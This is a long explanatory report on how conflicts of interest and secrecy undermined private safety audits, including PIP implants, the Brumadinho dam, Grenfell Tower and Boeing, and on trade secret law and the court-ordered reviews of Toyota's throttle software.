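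TÜV Rheinland argues in its defence that PIP deceived it, and that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case involving breast implants* (2017). PIP was insolvent by then, so the auditor was one of the few parties left to sue. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

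The EU court largely accepted the narrow view of an auditor's job. A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. But it had to act once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen consider what the judgment means for private certification in the EU more generally.

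Under this ruling, an auditor's duty to investigate grows when it finds evidence of a problem, so an auditor worried about lawsuits may prefer not to look very hard. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices.

National courts have disagreed about the same audits. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In a health insurer's lawsuit in 2020, it accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent, though disputes over compensation continued. Van Leeuwen (2017) argues in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods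 and Market Surveillance* that the cases show how hard it is to connect EU rules for approving products with liability for defective ones.

An earlier inspection makes the deception defence less convincing. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's French factory because the company wanted to sell implants in the United States, and reported at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. The inspectors did not uncover the silicone fraud, because those implants contained salt water, but they found faults in the kind of factory controls that TÜV Rheinland was there to check.

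### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people, many of them employees of Vale, the mine's owner. Brazilian rules required Vale to obtain regular declarations that the dam was stable. Engineers at TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary signed two in 2018, which Vale paid for.

A dam's factor of safety is the strength of its material divided by the load on it. At 1.0, the dam is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of about 1.09 for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. Outside experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The engineers still declared the dam stable, but recommended improving its drainage and monitoring. After the dam collapsed, experts hired by Vale's lawyers concluded that liquefaction was the cause.

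In May 2018 Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, wrote in an e-mail that the dam might not pass, and that Vale would as usual pressure the engineers and ask whether they would sign. He later told police that a Vale manager had asked him this, and that he took it as a threat to the contract. Prosecutors say that another engineering firm, Tractebel, had refused to certify the dam earlier that year and that Vale replaced it with TÜV SÜD. They also say that TÜV SÜD was selling Vale consulting services at the time.

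In the earlier calculation, q was the chance that an auditor would lose the client by honestly reporting a failure. If the prosecutors are right, Vale had just dropped a firm for refusing to sign, so q was high. The consulting contracts raised V, the value of keeping the client.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that its declarations followed the rules in force and that Vale was responsible for operating the dam safely. This defence has some force, because Brazil's mining regulator made 1.3 a legal minimum for this calculation only after the collapse. But the engineers' messages suggest that they doubted the dam would pass before they found a way to pass it. Vale, in its own defence, pointed out that outside specialists had certified the dam.

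A Brazilian Senate inquiry recommended in 2019 that prosecutors charge Vale and TÜV SÜD. In 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The case moved to the federal courts in 2023. In 2024 an appeal court dropped Vale's former chief executive from the case, and prosecutors challenged the decision. The federal court scheduled evidence hearings from February 2026 into 2027. Relatives and the municipality have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the company is based.

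### Grenfell Tower and its certifiers

In June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. It spread mainly because of new cladding made of thin aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, which burns fiercely. The insulation behind the panels was combustible foam. In its final report of September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry accused the makers of these products of "systematic dishonesty" and also criticised the bodies that had tested and certified them.

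A French subsidiary of the American company Arconic made the panels. In 2008, the British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified that they could be regarded as meeting Class 0, a British rating for how a surface behaves in a fire. Arconic had test results showing that the panels performed far worse when bent into box-like cassettes, the form builders used at Grenfell, but didn't give those results to the BBA. The BBA later asked Arconic for up-to-date information, didn't get it, and left the certificate in force.

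The inquiry found that Arconic had concealed the results, which supports the BBA's defence that its client misled it. But it also found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between its need to win and keep customers and the need to be rigorous enough for the people who relied on its certificates. Arconic denies misleading any certifier or selling an unsafe product.

The insulation maker Celotex had its product tested at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that ministers privatised in 1997. BRE built a tall test wall and lit a fire at its base. Celotex's first wall failed in February 2014. In May it tried again with fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical places, and passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards, so a builder who followed it would have built a different wall from the one that passed. The inquiry concluded that BRE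 was complicit. Celotex blamed former employees and has said that a wall matching the report's description passed a new test in 2018.

The third body, Local Authority Building Control (LABC), represents the council departments that approve building work in England and Wales. In 2009 it wrongly certified that insulation from another manufacturer, Kingspan, could be treated as a material of limited combustibility. The inquiry found that LABC had relied too readily on what manufacturers told it. Kingspan has apologised for its past conduct but says it did not cause the fire. Only a small amount of its insulation was on the tower.

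Incompetence is also part of the explanation. The inquiry criticised BRE for poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour. The national accreditation service, which checks that certifiers are competent, didn't correct these problems. The government had its own warning in 2001, when panels with a similar core burned violently in a test it had commissioned from BRE. No manufacturer was paying for that test, but the government still didn't publish the results.

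The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over the testing and certification of building products. In 2025 the government agreed to create a regulator but rejected giving it this role, arguing that a regulator that certified products would have its own conflict of interest. The police said in 2024 that decisions on criminal charges would not come before the end of 2026.

### How much depended on who paid

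An audit can fail at either of DeAngelo's two steps, discovering a problem or reporting it. Two of the cases failed mainly at reporting. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated the factor of safety themselves, and some of Boeing's representatives knew about the ten-second test. TÜV Rheinland mainly failed to discover the problem. At Grenfell, the BBA lacked the crucial results, while BRE had built the wall that its report misdescribed.

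Brumadinho is the clearest of the four examples of a conflict of interest leading to a false pass. If someone other than Vale had chosen and paid the checker, and its task and skills had stayed the same, the outcome would probably have been different. An engineer who couldn't lose the contract would have had little reason to accept a safety factor of 1.09. The dam might still have collapsed, but without a valid declaration Vale would have come under strong pressure to evacuate the canteen.

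PIP's fraud might well have gone undetected even if the French government had chosen the auditor. If that auditor had still visited with notice and read only the documents PIP showed it, it could easily have missed the industrial silicone too. The audit needed a wider scope, including surprise visits and product tests. Payment by PIP may still have mattered indirectly, because an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to interpret its task narrowly.

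Payment by clients explains only part of what went wrong at Grenfell. With no customer to please, the BBA would have found it easier to withdraw the certificate, and BRE would have had less reason to leave the boards out of its report. But changing who paid wouldn't have given the BBA the results that Arconic was hiding, or made BRE's staff better scientists.

The 737 MAX case is harder to judge because outside engineers would have had less to fear than Boeing's employees from reporting the simulator test, but might never have heard of it. The 2020 law tries to keep the benefit of employees' access to information by requiring the company to disclose more and making it easier for employees to talk to the FAA. The disclosure duty is probably more useful, provided the FAA can detect omissions, because it doesn't depend on an employee taking the risk of speaking up.

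TÜV Rheinland and the BBA both say that their clients deceived them. That is a fair defence only if the auditor did everything a careful auditor would have done, because one reason people want an outside audit is that the manufacturer might be lying. The defence that the task was narrow can be legally sound even when the audit serves the public badly. Few women who chose a certified implant, for example, can have known that nobody had tested its contents.

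### What a list of disasters leaves out

All four cases involved private checkers and ended badly, so they can't show how often private checks fail or whether government inspectors would do better. In American aviation, manufacturers' staff and other private designees often carry out more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. Yet according to the House committee, US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when they flew more than ten million flights a year.

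That record doesn't prove the present system is safe, because regulators had approved many of the aircraft then in service before the FAA expanded delegation in 2005. The committee points out that regulators later grounded the 787 and the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed under the expanded system. But two models are too few to support a conclusion about delegation, especially since the 787's battery fires had other causes as well.

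Inquiries can also make ordinary pressure look like the cause of a disaster. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of representatives had perceived undue pressure, and they can't all have been approving dangerous designs. Even if pressure made no difference, investigators examining a random Boeing design would often find an engineer who had felt it. People who write about audits also tend to choose cases with the most damning e-mails. A message expressing worry is therefore stronger evidence when it concerns the specific fault that later killed people, as at Brumadinho, than when it is a general complaint about deadlines.

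Successful audits mostly go unnoticed. When an engineer refuses to sign off on a dam and the owner repairs it, there is no accident to investigate. Tractebel's refusal became widely known only because the dam later collapsed.

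## What trade secret law lets a manufacturer withhold from reviewers

The congressional committee that investigated the 737 MAX could demand Boeing's internal records. Auditors and journalists have no such power, and a manufacturer that refuses to show them a design or test result often calls it a trade secret. Secrecy can be a good reason not to publish a design, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a reviewer from reading it in confidence.

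Suppose a carmaker sells cars with software that brakes automatically when radar and camera readings suggest a crash is likely. Above 80 km/h, the software ignores most stationary objects so that the car doesn't stop for road signs and bridges, but it may also ignore a broken-down lorry. The company keeps its source code and test records secret.

### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets American companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), as amended by that act, almost any business or engineering information can qualify if the company takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and rivals cannot readily discover it by proper means.

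The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets a similar test, but that test depends on what is generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information.

The car's braking code would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret under both American and EU law, but the fact that the car does not brake for lorries might not. Both allow people to learn a secret by testing or taking apart a product they have lawfully obtained, although in the EU a contract can sometimes forbid it. If anyone can buy the car and drive it at a foam lorry on a test track, rivals can readily discover how it behaves.

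Records of failed tests are harder to classify. A rival could use them to avoid the same mistakes, which gives them some value as secrets. Under the EU directive's preamble, information also has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the company's business or financial interests. A broad reading could cover a report of a dangerous fault, because publishing it would hurt sales. But the preamble also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, so a court could refuse to protect a record that is valuable only because keeping it secret hides a danger. Neither definition excludes information just because it concerns safety.

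### Why a secret can survive a review

A manufacturer can let an auditor read its code in confidence without losing the trade secret. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticides, that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. American law also lets the owner sue someone who learned a secret under a duty of confidence and then disclosed it, which would make little sense if telling that person had already ended the secret.

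Trade secret law seldom forbids a review, but it doesn't require one either. A carmaker can refuse to show an auditor its code for any reason, unless some other law gives the auditor a right to see it. When a company tells a reviewer that trade secrecy prevents access, it has usually chosen to refuse. An exception is code that belongs to a supplier, which the carmaker may have promised not to show to anyone else.

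### What an auditor may see and repeat

A legislature can give auditors access without weakening a company's protection against rivals. Under the EU directive, people may lawfully acquire, use or disclose a trade secret to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. The preamble gives statutory audits as an example, and adds that the recipient may still have to keep the secret confidential.

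What the auditor may tell other people is a harder question. A public warning that the car may not brake for a stationary lorry would reveal nothing about how the code works, and it probably wouldn't reveal a trade secret if a simple track test would show the same thing. But the auditor's contract may forbid the warning, since confidentiality agreements often cover much more than trade secrets. A legislature that wanted auditors to warn the public would therefore have to override such contracts, because narrowing the definition of a trade secret wouldn't be enough.

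### What a regulator may demand and publish

Regulators can obtain more information than auditors because they can refuse to let a product go on sale. The EU directive leaves in place any rules that require companies to give trade secrets to public authorities. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, which should make companies less afraid to hand them over. Trade secret law would not have excused Boeing from telling the FAA about the ten-second simulator test.

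A regulator may also want to publish what it receives. A 1978 US law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclose much of the health, safety and environmental data that pesticide manufacturers submitted and, after a period of exclusive use, consider it when assessing rivals' products. One manufacturer, Monsanto, had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data for the EPA. It argued that publishing the data would take its private property for public use, which the US Constitution allows only if the government pays just compensation.

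The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets can be property. But it held that whether disclosing the company's data would be a taking depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted it.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise to keep safety data secret | No |
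| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA had to protect information that Monsanto had marked, and the EPA accepted, as a trade secret | Yes, unless Monsanto received enough compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health and safety data | No |

Even for the data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential, Monsanto could only seek compensation, and the Supreme Court held that the lower court was wrong to stop the EPA from applying the law. Before it collects braking tests, a road-safety regulator should therefore announce that it will publish them. If it promises secrecy and later publishes the tests anyway, it may have to compensate the manufacturer.

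The weak point in the Monsanto ruling is that the Supreme Court called the company's submissions voluntary, although it couldn't sell its pesticides without them. Later courts have not read the ruling as permission to publish everything. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over raisins, the Supreme Court described the Monsanto ruling as one about dangerous products. Automatic brakes seem closer to pesticides than to raisins, but publishing the braking code, like publishing a cigarette recipe, would be harder to defend than publishing test results.

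Drug companies are now testing how far the Monsanto ruling reaches. Oregon requires them to explain large price rises, and the state can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. By December 2023 the companies had claimed trade secrecy more than 10,500 times, and the state had published none of the information they claimed. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected the argument that every such publication would be a taking. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, and the justices have asked for the federal government's view, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. A ruling would also matter to carmakers, because one of the questions, listed on SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) page,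 is whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect the government to keep their secrets.

In a similar dispute, Elon Musk's company xAI claimed that a California law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data was a taking. LawAI, a legal research institute, knew of no case in which a company had persuaded a court that disclosing a trade secret is a taking whatever the circumstances. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and found the taking claim too abstract. The appeals court heard the case in November and had not ruled by the end of the month. The judge's reasoning suggests that a company should have to identify its secret before it can use secrecy as a defence.

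### What a court may order

If a driver sues a carmaker after a crash, her lawyers can ask the judge to make the company hand over the relevant code. American judges usually protect its secrecy with a protective order, which typically names who may see the code, forbids them to use it outside the case, and requires them to return or destroy their copies afterwards. Experts working for Toyota owners examined the company's source code under such restrictions.

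In lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, the EU's trade secrets directive lets judges limit who sees the evidence and publish only the non-confidential parts of their decisions. For injury claims, a 2024 directive on product liability lets courts order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence while protecting their secrets.

A protective order can give an expert far better access than most auditors get, but the expert may have to keep quiet about a danger to other drivers, especially if the parties settle before a public trial. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator recommended that protective orders and settlements let the parties give it information about safety defects. This is a sensible compromise, because the regulator can order a recall without publishing the code.

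### What the public may learn

Anyone can request records from American federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information. For decades, an agency that wanted to withhold information a company had been required to submit generally had to show that releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

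The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, in a case about a newspaper that wanted to know how much each grocery store received in food stamps. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, not just embarrassment.

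Under the majority's rule, the regulator could probably refuse to release the carmaker's lorry tests. Breyer's rule might not help the public much either, because losing sales after people learn about a fault is an economic harm. A rule that counted only harm from rivals using the information would better distinguish valuable methods from damaging facts.

The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that although the public might see less information after the ruling, some companies might give the government more. That is reasonable if the regulator is competent and independent, but not if the public needs the records to find out whether the regulator is doing its job.

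A passengers' group asked for the documents the FAA had relied on when it let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again. The agency found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen" on the subject, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) that general promises of transparency did not commit the FAA to releasing these documents. The court also let the agency withhold some of its own comments because they would have revealed Boeing's methods. A Boeing employee had told the court that even the tables of contents would reveal how the company gets its designs approved.

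Some of this information was probably valuable to rivals, since proving that a flight-control system is safe takes a lot of work. But six aviation safety experts supported the request, and without the documents, outside engineers couldn't properly check the FAA's second approval of a plane whose first approval had gone badly wrong. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) uses these documents as an example of records that could show the public whether agencies oversee companies properly.

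### Employees who report a danger

An engineer at a manufacturer may be able to reveal a safety problem even if the company forbids it. The U.S. Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who gives the secret to a newspaper. The European Union's trade secrets directive goes further and requires courts to dismiss claims against people who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the public interest.

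The American rule might not protect the engineer if the car is dangerous but the company has broken no law. This could happen, for example, if no standard covers stationary lorries and the car's behaviour doesn't count as a defect that the company must report. "Wrongdoing" in the EU directive might cover hiding a known danger, but the engineer would have to take the risk before any court had decided whether it does.

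### The manufacturers' case for secrecy

Manufacturers have good reason to worry about leaks, because they can't make a published secret private again. A manufacturer can sue an auditor who leaks its braking code, but it has to prove where the leak came from, and the damage may be far more than a small audit firm can pay.

A reviewer can also help a rival unintentionally. Few people understand braking software well, and many of them work for other carmakers or hope to. An honest engineer who has studied one company's code can't forget it when advising another. The carmaker can ask reviewers not to work for competitors for a year or two, but then fewer people will agree to do the review. The 1978 pesticide law dealt with a similar problem by forbidding the EPA to give data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the consent of the company that submitted it.

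Companies also argue that they will invest less if rivals can use their work for free. In Monsanto's case, the trial court found that developing a pesticide typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and that companies usually waited 14 to 22 years for any return. But the Supreme Court noted that Monsanto had continued to expand its research after the 1978 law allowed disclosure. This suggests that a country can publish safety data without removing the incentive to produce it, although the evidence comes from only one company and the law also gave companies ten years of exclusive use of their data on new ingredients.

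*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's argument that even a partial account of its training data sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

### The case for more disclosure

Legal scholars have challenged trade secrecy where people can't protect themselves by choosing another product. In *Secrecy and Unaccountability* (2007), David Levine argued that it should give way to transparency when private companies provide public infrastructure such as voting machines, since voters have to use whatever machine their county has bought. The argument is weaker for cars because buyers can choose a different make, though other road users have no say in that choice. Some suppliers might charge governments more if they had to give up their secrets,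 but for voting machines the transparency would often be worth the higher price.

In 2015 a California appeals court let the developer of a DNA-analysis program withhold its source code from a man accused of murder, although the trial judge had ordered disclosure under a protective order. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) argues that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases, because protective orders can already prevent leaks. By that reasoning, if prosecutors used a car's braking records against its driver, the driver's expert could examine the car's code. The argument is strong because the company would only have to trust one more reader bound by a court order, while the defendant could lose his freedom.

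Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski went further in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), arguing that the US Food and Drug Administration can and should publish much more of the clinical trial data it holds, without waiting for requests, and that it can restrict how recipients use the data. Trial results can show doctors whether a drug works without showing a rival how to make it. For the carmaker, the equivalent would be the results of its braking tests rather than its code. But drug companies often have patents and periods of exclusive sales to protect them after publication, while a carmaker that relies on secrecy to protect its software may have no such protection.

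The 1978 pesticide law is a practical compromise that generally lets the EPA disclose health and safety data but not manufacturing processes, unless disclosing the process is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. A similar law for cars could require companies to publish the situations in which their brakes failed to respond, but let them keep the code private.

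### Secrets that protect drivers

Manufacturers also say that publishing designs would help attackers. This argument is separate from commercial secrecy because the risk is to drivers, not shareholders. To claim commercial secrecy, a company has to show that rivals would profit from the information. If it withholds designs for security reasons, it should have to show that publication would make attacks easier and that this danger outweighs the benefit of warning users and letting more experts look for faults.

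Suppose a reviewer discovers that a certain sticker on a road sign makes the car brake suddenly on a motorway. Publishing the pattern before the company has updated the software could get people killed, even if the pattern has no commercial value. Knowing about the lorry problem, by contrast, gives an attacker little and lets drivers watch for stopped vehicles.

Secrecy for security reasons should also usually be temporary. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell the maker privately and publish after a set period, often 90 days, to give the maker time to fix it. Cryptographers have long held that a secure system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about its design except the key. If a car's brakes are safe only while their code is secret, they have a fault that the carmaker needs to repair, and whoever reviews the code in confidence should be able to set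 a date for publishing it.

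## Reviews of secret source code in cars, voting machines and breath testers

Courts and government agencies have occasionally made manufacturers show outsiders their source code, the human-readable text of a program. The reviewers often found faults that earlier checks had missed, but showing that those faults hurt anyone has been much harder. Toyota is the best-documented case, because three groups examined related electronics under very different terms.

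### Three reviews of Toyota's throttle

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota used sensors, a motor and software in place of the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls engine power. Between 2000 and 2010, American regulators received 3,054 reports of Toyotas accelerating unintentionally. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick. People disagreed about whether the electronics were also to blame.

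| | Exponent | NASA | Michael Barr's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hired them | Toyota's defence lawyers | The US road-safety regulator | Lawyers for people suing Toyota |
| Time | Interim report after two months, full report later | About four months on the software | About 18 months |
| Access | No limit on scope or budget, according to Toyota | The main engine code, with help from Toyota's engineers | The main engine code for several models, and the code of a second chip |
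| Conclusion | No defect that could cause unintended acceleration | No proof that electronics were to blame, but no proof that they weren't | Defects that could cause it, and probably did in one fatal crash |

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, started work in December 2009. Toyota called the study independent and promised peer review and publication. But Exponent addressed its engagement letter to a law firm defending Toyota, under the subject "Toyota Class Actions", and offered consulting related to those lawsuits. Hester (2010), a lawyer for Toyota, sent the letter and contract terms to Congress. Under those terms, the client could end the work by written notice, and if a court ordered Exponent to testify or produce documents, Exponent would tell the client so that the client could object. These terms are reasonable for a consultant helping a defendant but poor for an independent investigator.

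Toyota's payments to Exponent rose from $469,000 in 2000 to $2.1 million in 2009, but never reached 1% of the firm's revenue. Financial auditors treat 10% or 15% as a warning sign. A firm that helps many manufacturers defend lawsuits may still care how the others would react if it blamed one of them.

For its interim report, Exponent bought six Toyota and Lexus cars and could not make any of them accelerate unintentionally, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota says outside firm confirms no problems with its cars electronics*. Six cars are very few for finding a rare fault, and NASA later estimated that drivers reported unintended acceleration about once a year for every 100,000 vehicles. Trying to provoke the fault, as Exponent did, improves the odds only if the engineers guess correctly what triggers it.

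Exponent also responded to one of Toyota's critics, David Gilbert, an automotive technology professor who had shown on ABC News that he could make a Toyota's engine race by altering the wiring of its pedal sensors. Exponent (2010) replied that he had done little more than connect the wires to a specially engineered circuit. NASA's later findings partly supported both sides. NASA found that two precise electrical faults in the pedal could in theory open the throttle without leaving an error code. It found one such fault in a real pedal, where a microscopic whisker of tin had grown between two contacts, but saw no sign that both faults were occurring together in ordinary cars.

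Toyota eventually published Exponent's full reports, which found no defect in the electronics or software that could cause unintended acceleration. Ashish Arora, an engineer who had worked at Exponent, was Toyota's software expert in court.

### What NASA could and could not see

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA for help in March 2010 and agreed to reimburse its costs. NASA's engineers had no reason to please Toyota. NHTSA had already investigated Toyota several times without finding an electronic fault, so it may not have been eager for NASA to find one, but nothing suggests that NHTSA influenced the result.

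NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) reports that its team had unrestricted access to the design, drawings and source code of Toyota's throttle system. The team studied the software at two sites in California from mid-April to mid-August 2010. Toyota supplied software for translating material from Japanese, and its engineers answered questions through an interpreter. The team concentrated on more than 280,000 lines of code from the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. It used automated tools to search for common programming errors, built mathematical models of the throttle control, and checked the models against real cars.

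The engineers also tested six cars whose owners had complained, exposing them to radio interference well above the levels used for certification. The interference made some engines slow down or stall but didn't make any car accelerate.

NASA concluded that electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described, but added that a lack of proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results in February 2011, saying that the two agencies had identified no electronic cause of dangerous incidents. That statement was accurate but easy to misread as proof that the electronics were safe.

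Outsiders had trouble checking the work. The government blacked out parts of NASA's report and of NHTSA's companion volume, *Technical assessment of Toyota electronic throttle control (ETC) systems* (2011). Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked for lawyers suing carmakers, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult to learn how the agencies reached their conclusions. Statisticians it hired from Quality Control Systems Corp. tried to reproduce the analysis of complaints and repairs. Their report, *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), criticised NASA for studying too narrow a scenario.

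### Barr's guarded room

The third group worked for Toyota's opponents. *Text of @embeddedbarr Michael Barr's censored blog post after Bookout trial win* (Benjaminson, 2014) reproduces a post in which Michael Barr, a specialist in the software built into machines, explained that lawyers for people suing Toyota had hired him. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, which handled the federal lawsuits, protected Toyota's source code more strictly than its other confidential documents.

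Barr's team read the code in a room in Maryland with five cubicles. Guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out or wore a belt or watch, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). The consultancy reports that Barr spent more than 20 months on the review. According to his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he and three other engineers from his firm spent about 18 months on it. They also had NASA's report to guide their search.

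Barr's team saw important code that NASA never received. It ran on a second chip in the Camry that checked the main processor. A supplier, Denso, had written it, and a Toyota witness testified that Toyota itself didn't receive it. A manufacturer's promise of full access therefore means less when the manufacturer doesn't hold all the code.

### How the software might lose control of the throttle

The Camry's main processor switched rapidly between 24 small programs, called tasks. The operating system kept a record in memory of which tasks should be running. Changing one bit (a 0 or 1) in that record could stop a task until someone restarted the car, which engineers call task death. An electrical disturbance can flip a bit, and so can a bug that makes the software write to the wrong part of memory.

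The most important task, which the court called Task X to keep its name secret, calculated how far the throttle should open. It also ran the cruise control and the main processor's fail-safe modes. If Task X stopped running, the software driving the throttle motor would keep working and could hold the throttle at the last setting it had received. The driver's pressure on the accelerator would then have no effect. In one test where Task X stopped running, a Camry with its speed set at 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

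Carmakers can protect data in memory by mirroring it, which means storing each value in two places and comparing the copies. NASA believed that Toyota mirrored all the critical values. Barr found that Toyota had not mirrored the target throttle angle or the operating system's record of running tasks.

Another protection is error detection and correction, in which the hardware uses extra bits to find and repair a flipped bit. Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA in an e-mail that the 2005 Camry had this protection when it didn't. NASA's report listed it among the car's defences.

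They also got different figures for the stack, the area of memory where software stores temporary data. If the stack overflows, the software can overwrite neighboring memory. The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes. Toyota told NASA that the software used at most 41%, which would leave about 2,400 bytes free. Barr calculated 94%, which would leave about 250. His figure didn't include recursion, in which a function calls itself, which makes its memory use hard to predict.

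If Barr was right, NASA based part of its reassurance on incorrect answers from Toyota, the company under review, though Toyota's engineers may simply have made mistakes. NASA had only four months to read 280,000 lines of code and check everything Toyota said about them.

Barr also reported what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped. In at least one vehicle test, the car failed to detect that 15 of them had stopped. Nobody could test every combination of running and stopped tasks, because there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, before counting what the car was doing at the time.

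The coding-rule violations found in the Camry's software are good evidence that the development process was careless, but weak evidence that the car was dangerous. The car industry has voluntary rules for writing safer code. NASA checked 35 of them and found 7,134 violations, and Barr checked a full set and found 81,514. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor, also testified for the plaintiffs, as he discloses in slides about the case (Koopman 2014). He told the jury to expect one major bug for every 30 violations. That would mean about 2,700 major bugs in the Camry, but neither team reported finding close to that many.

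### Whether the software caused a crash

In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of her 2005 Camry while leaving a highway in Oklahoma. She applied the parking brake, which left a skid mark 150 feet long, but the car crossed the road and hit an embankment. She was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

At the trial in October 2013, Barr said that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, but acknowledged that he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty. The car's computer kept no record of software failures, and restarting the engine cleared the problem.

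The weakest part of Barr's explanation concerns the brakes. If the driver pressed the brake pedal after Task X had died, the second chip was supposed to detect this and cut the engine's power. Toyota argued in another case that this fail-safe would always close a frozen throttle when the driver braked. Barr replied that if the driver was already braking when the task died, the fail-safe would act only after she had lifted her foot completely. His account of the crash therefore holds only if Task X died while Bookout was braking and she never fully released the pedal afterwards. That could have happened, since many people who pump their brakes don't let go completely, but the circumstances are narrow.

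The jury found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could consider punitive damages. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers gave much of the credit to skid marks showing that Bookout had been braking, so we can't treat the verdict as a technical finding about Task X.

A federal judge, James Selna, was stricter about similar evidence in the same month. His case concerned Ida St. John, whose Camry left a stop sign in Georgia and hit a school gymnasium. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, he let Barr explain task death and its possible effects but not tell the jury that it had caused the crash, because none of the plaintiff's experts could identify the specific fault responsible. He still allowed a trial on the claims about the car's design and Toyota's failure to warn drivers,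 Claims Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) reported. He reasoned that the law shouldn't require the plaintiff to trace a software failure when Toyota's software didn't record its own failures.

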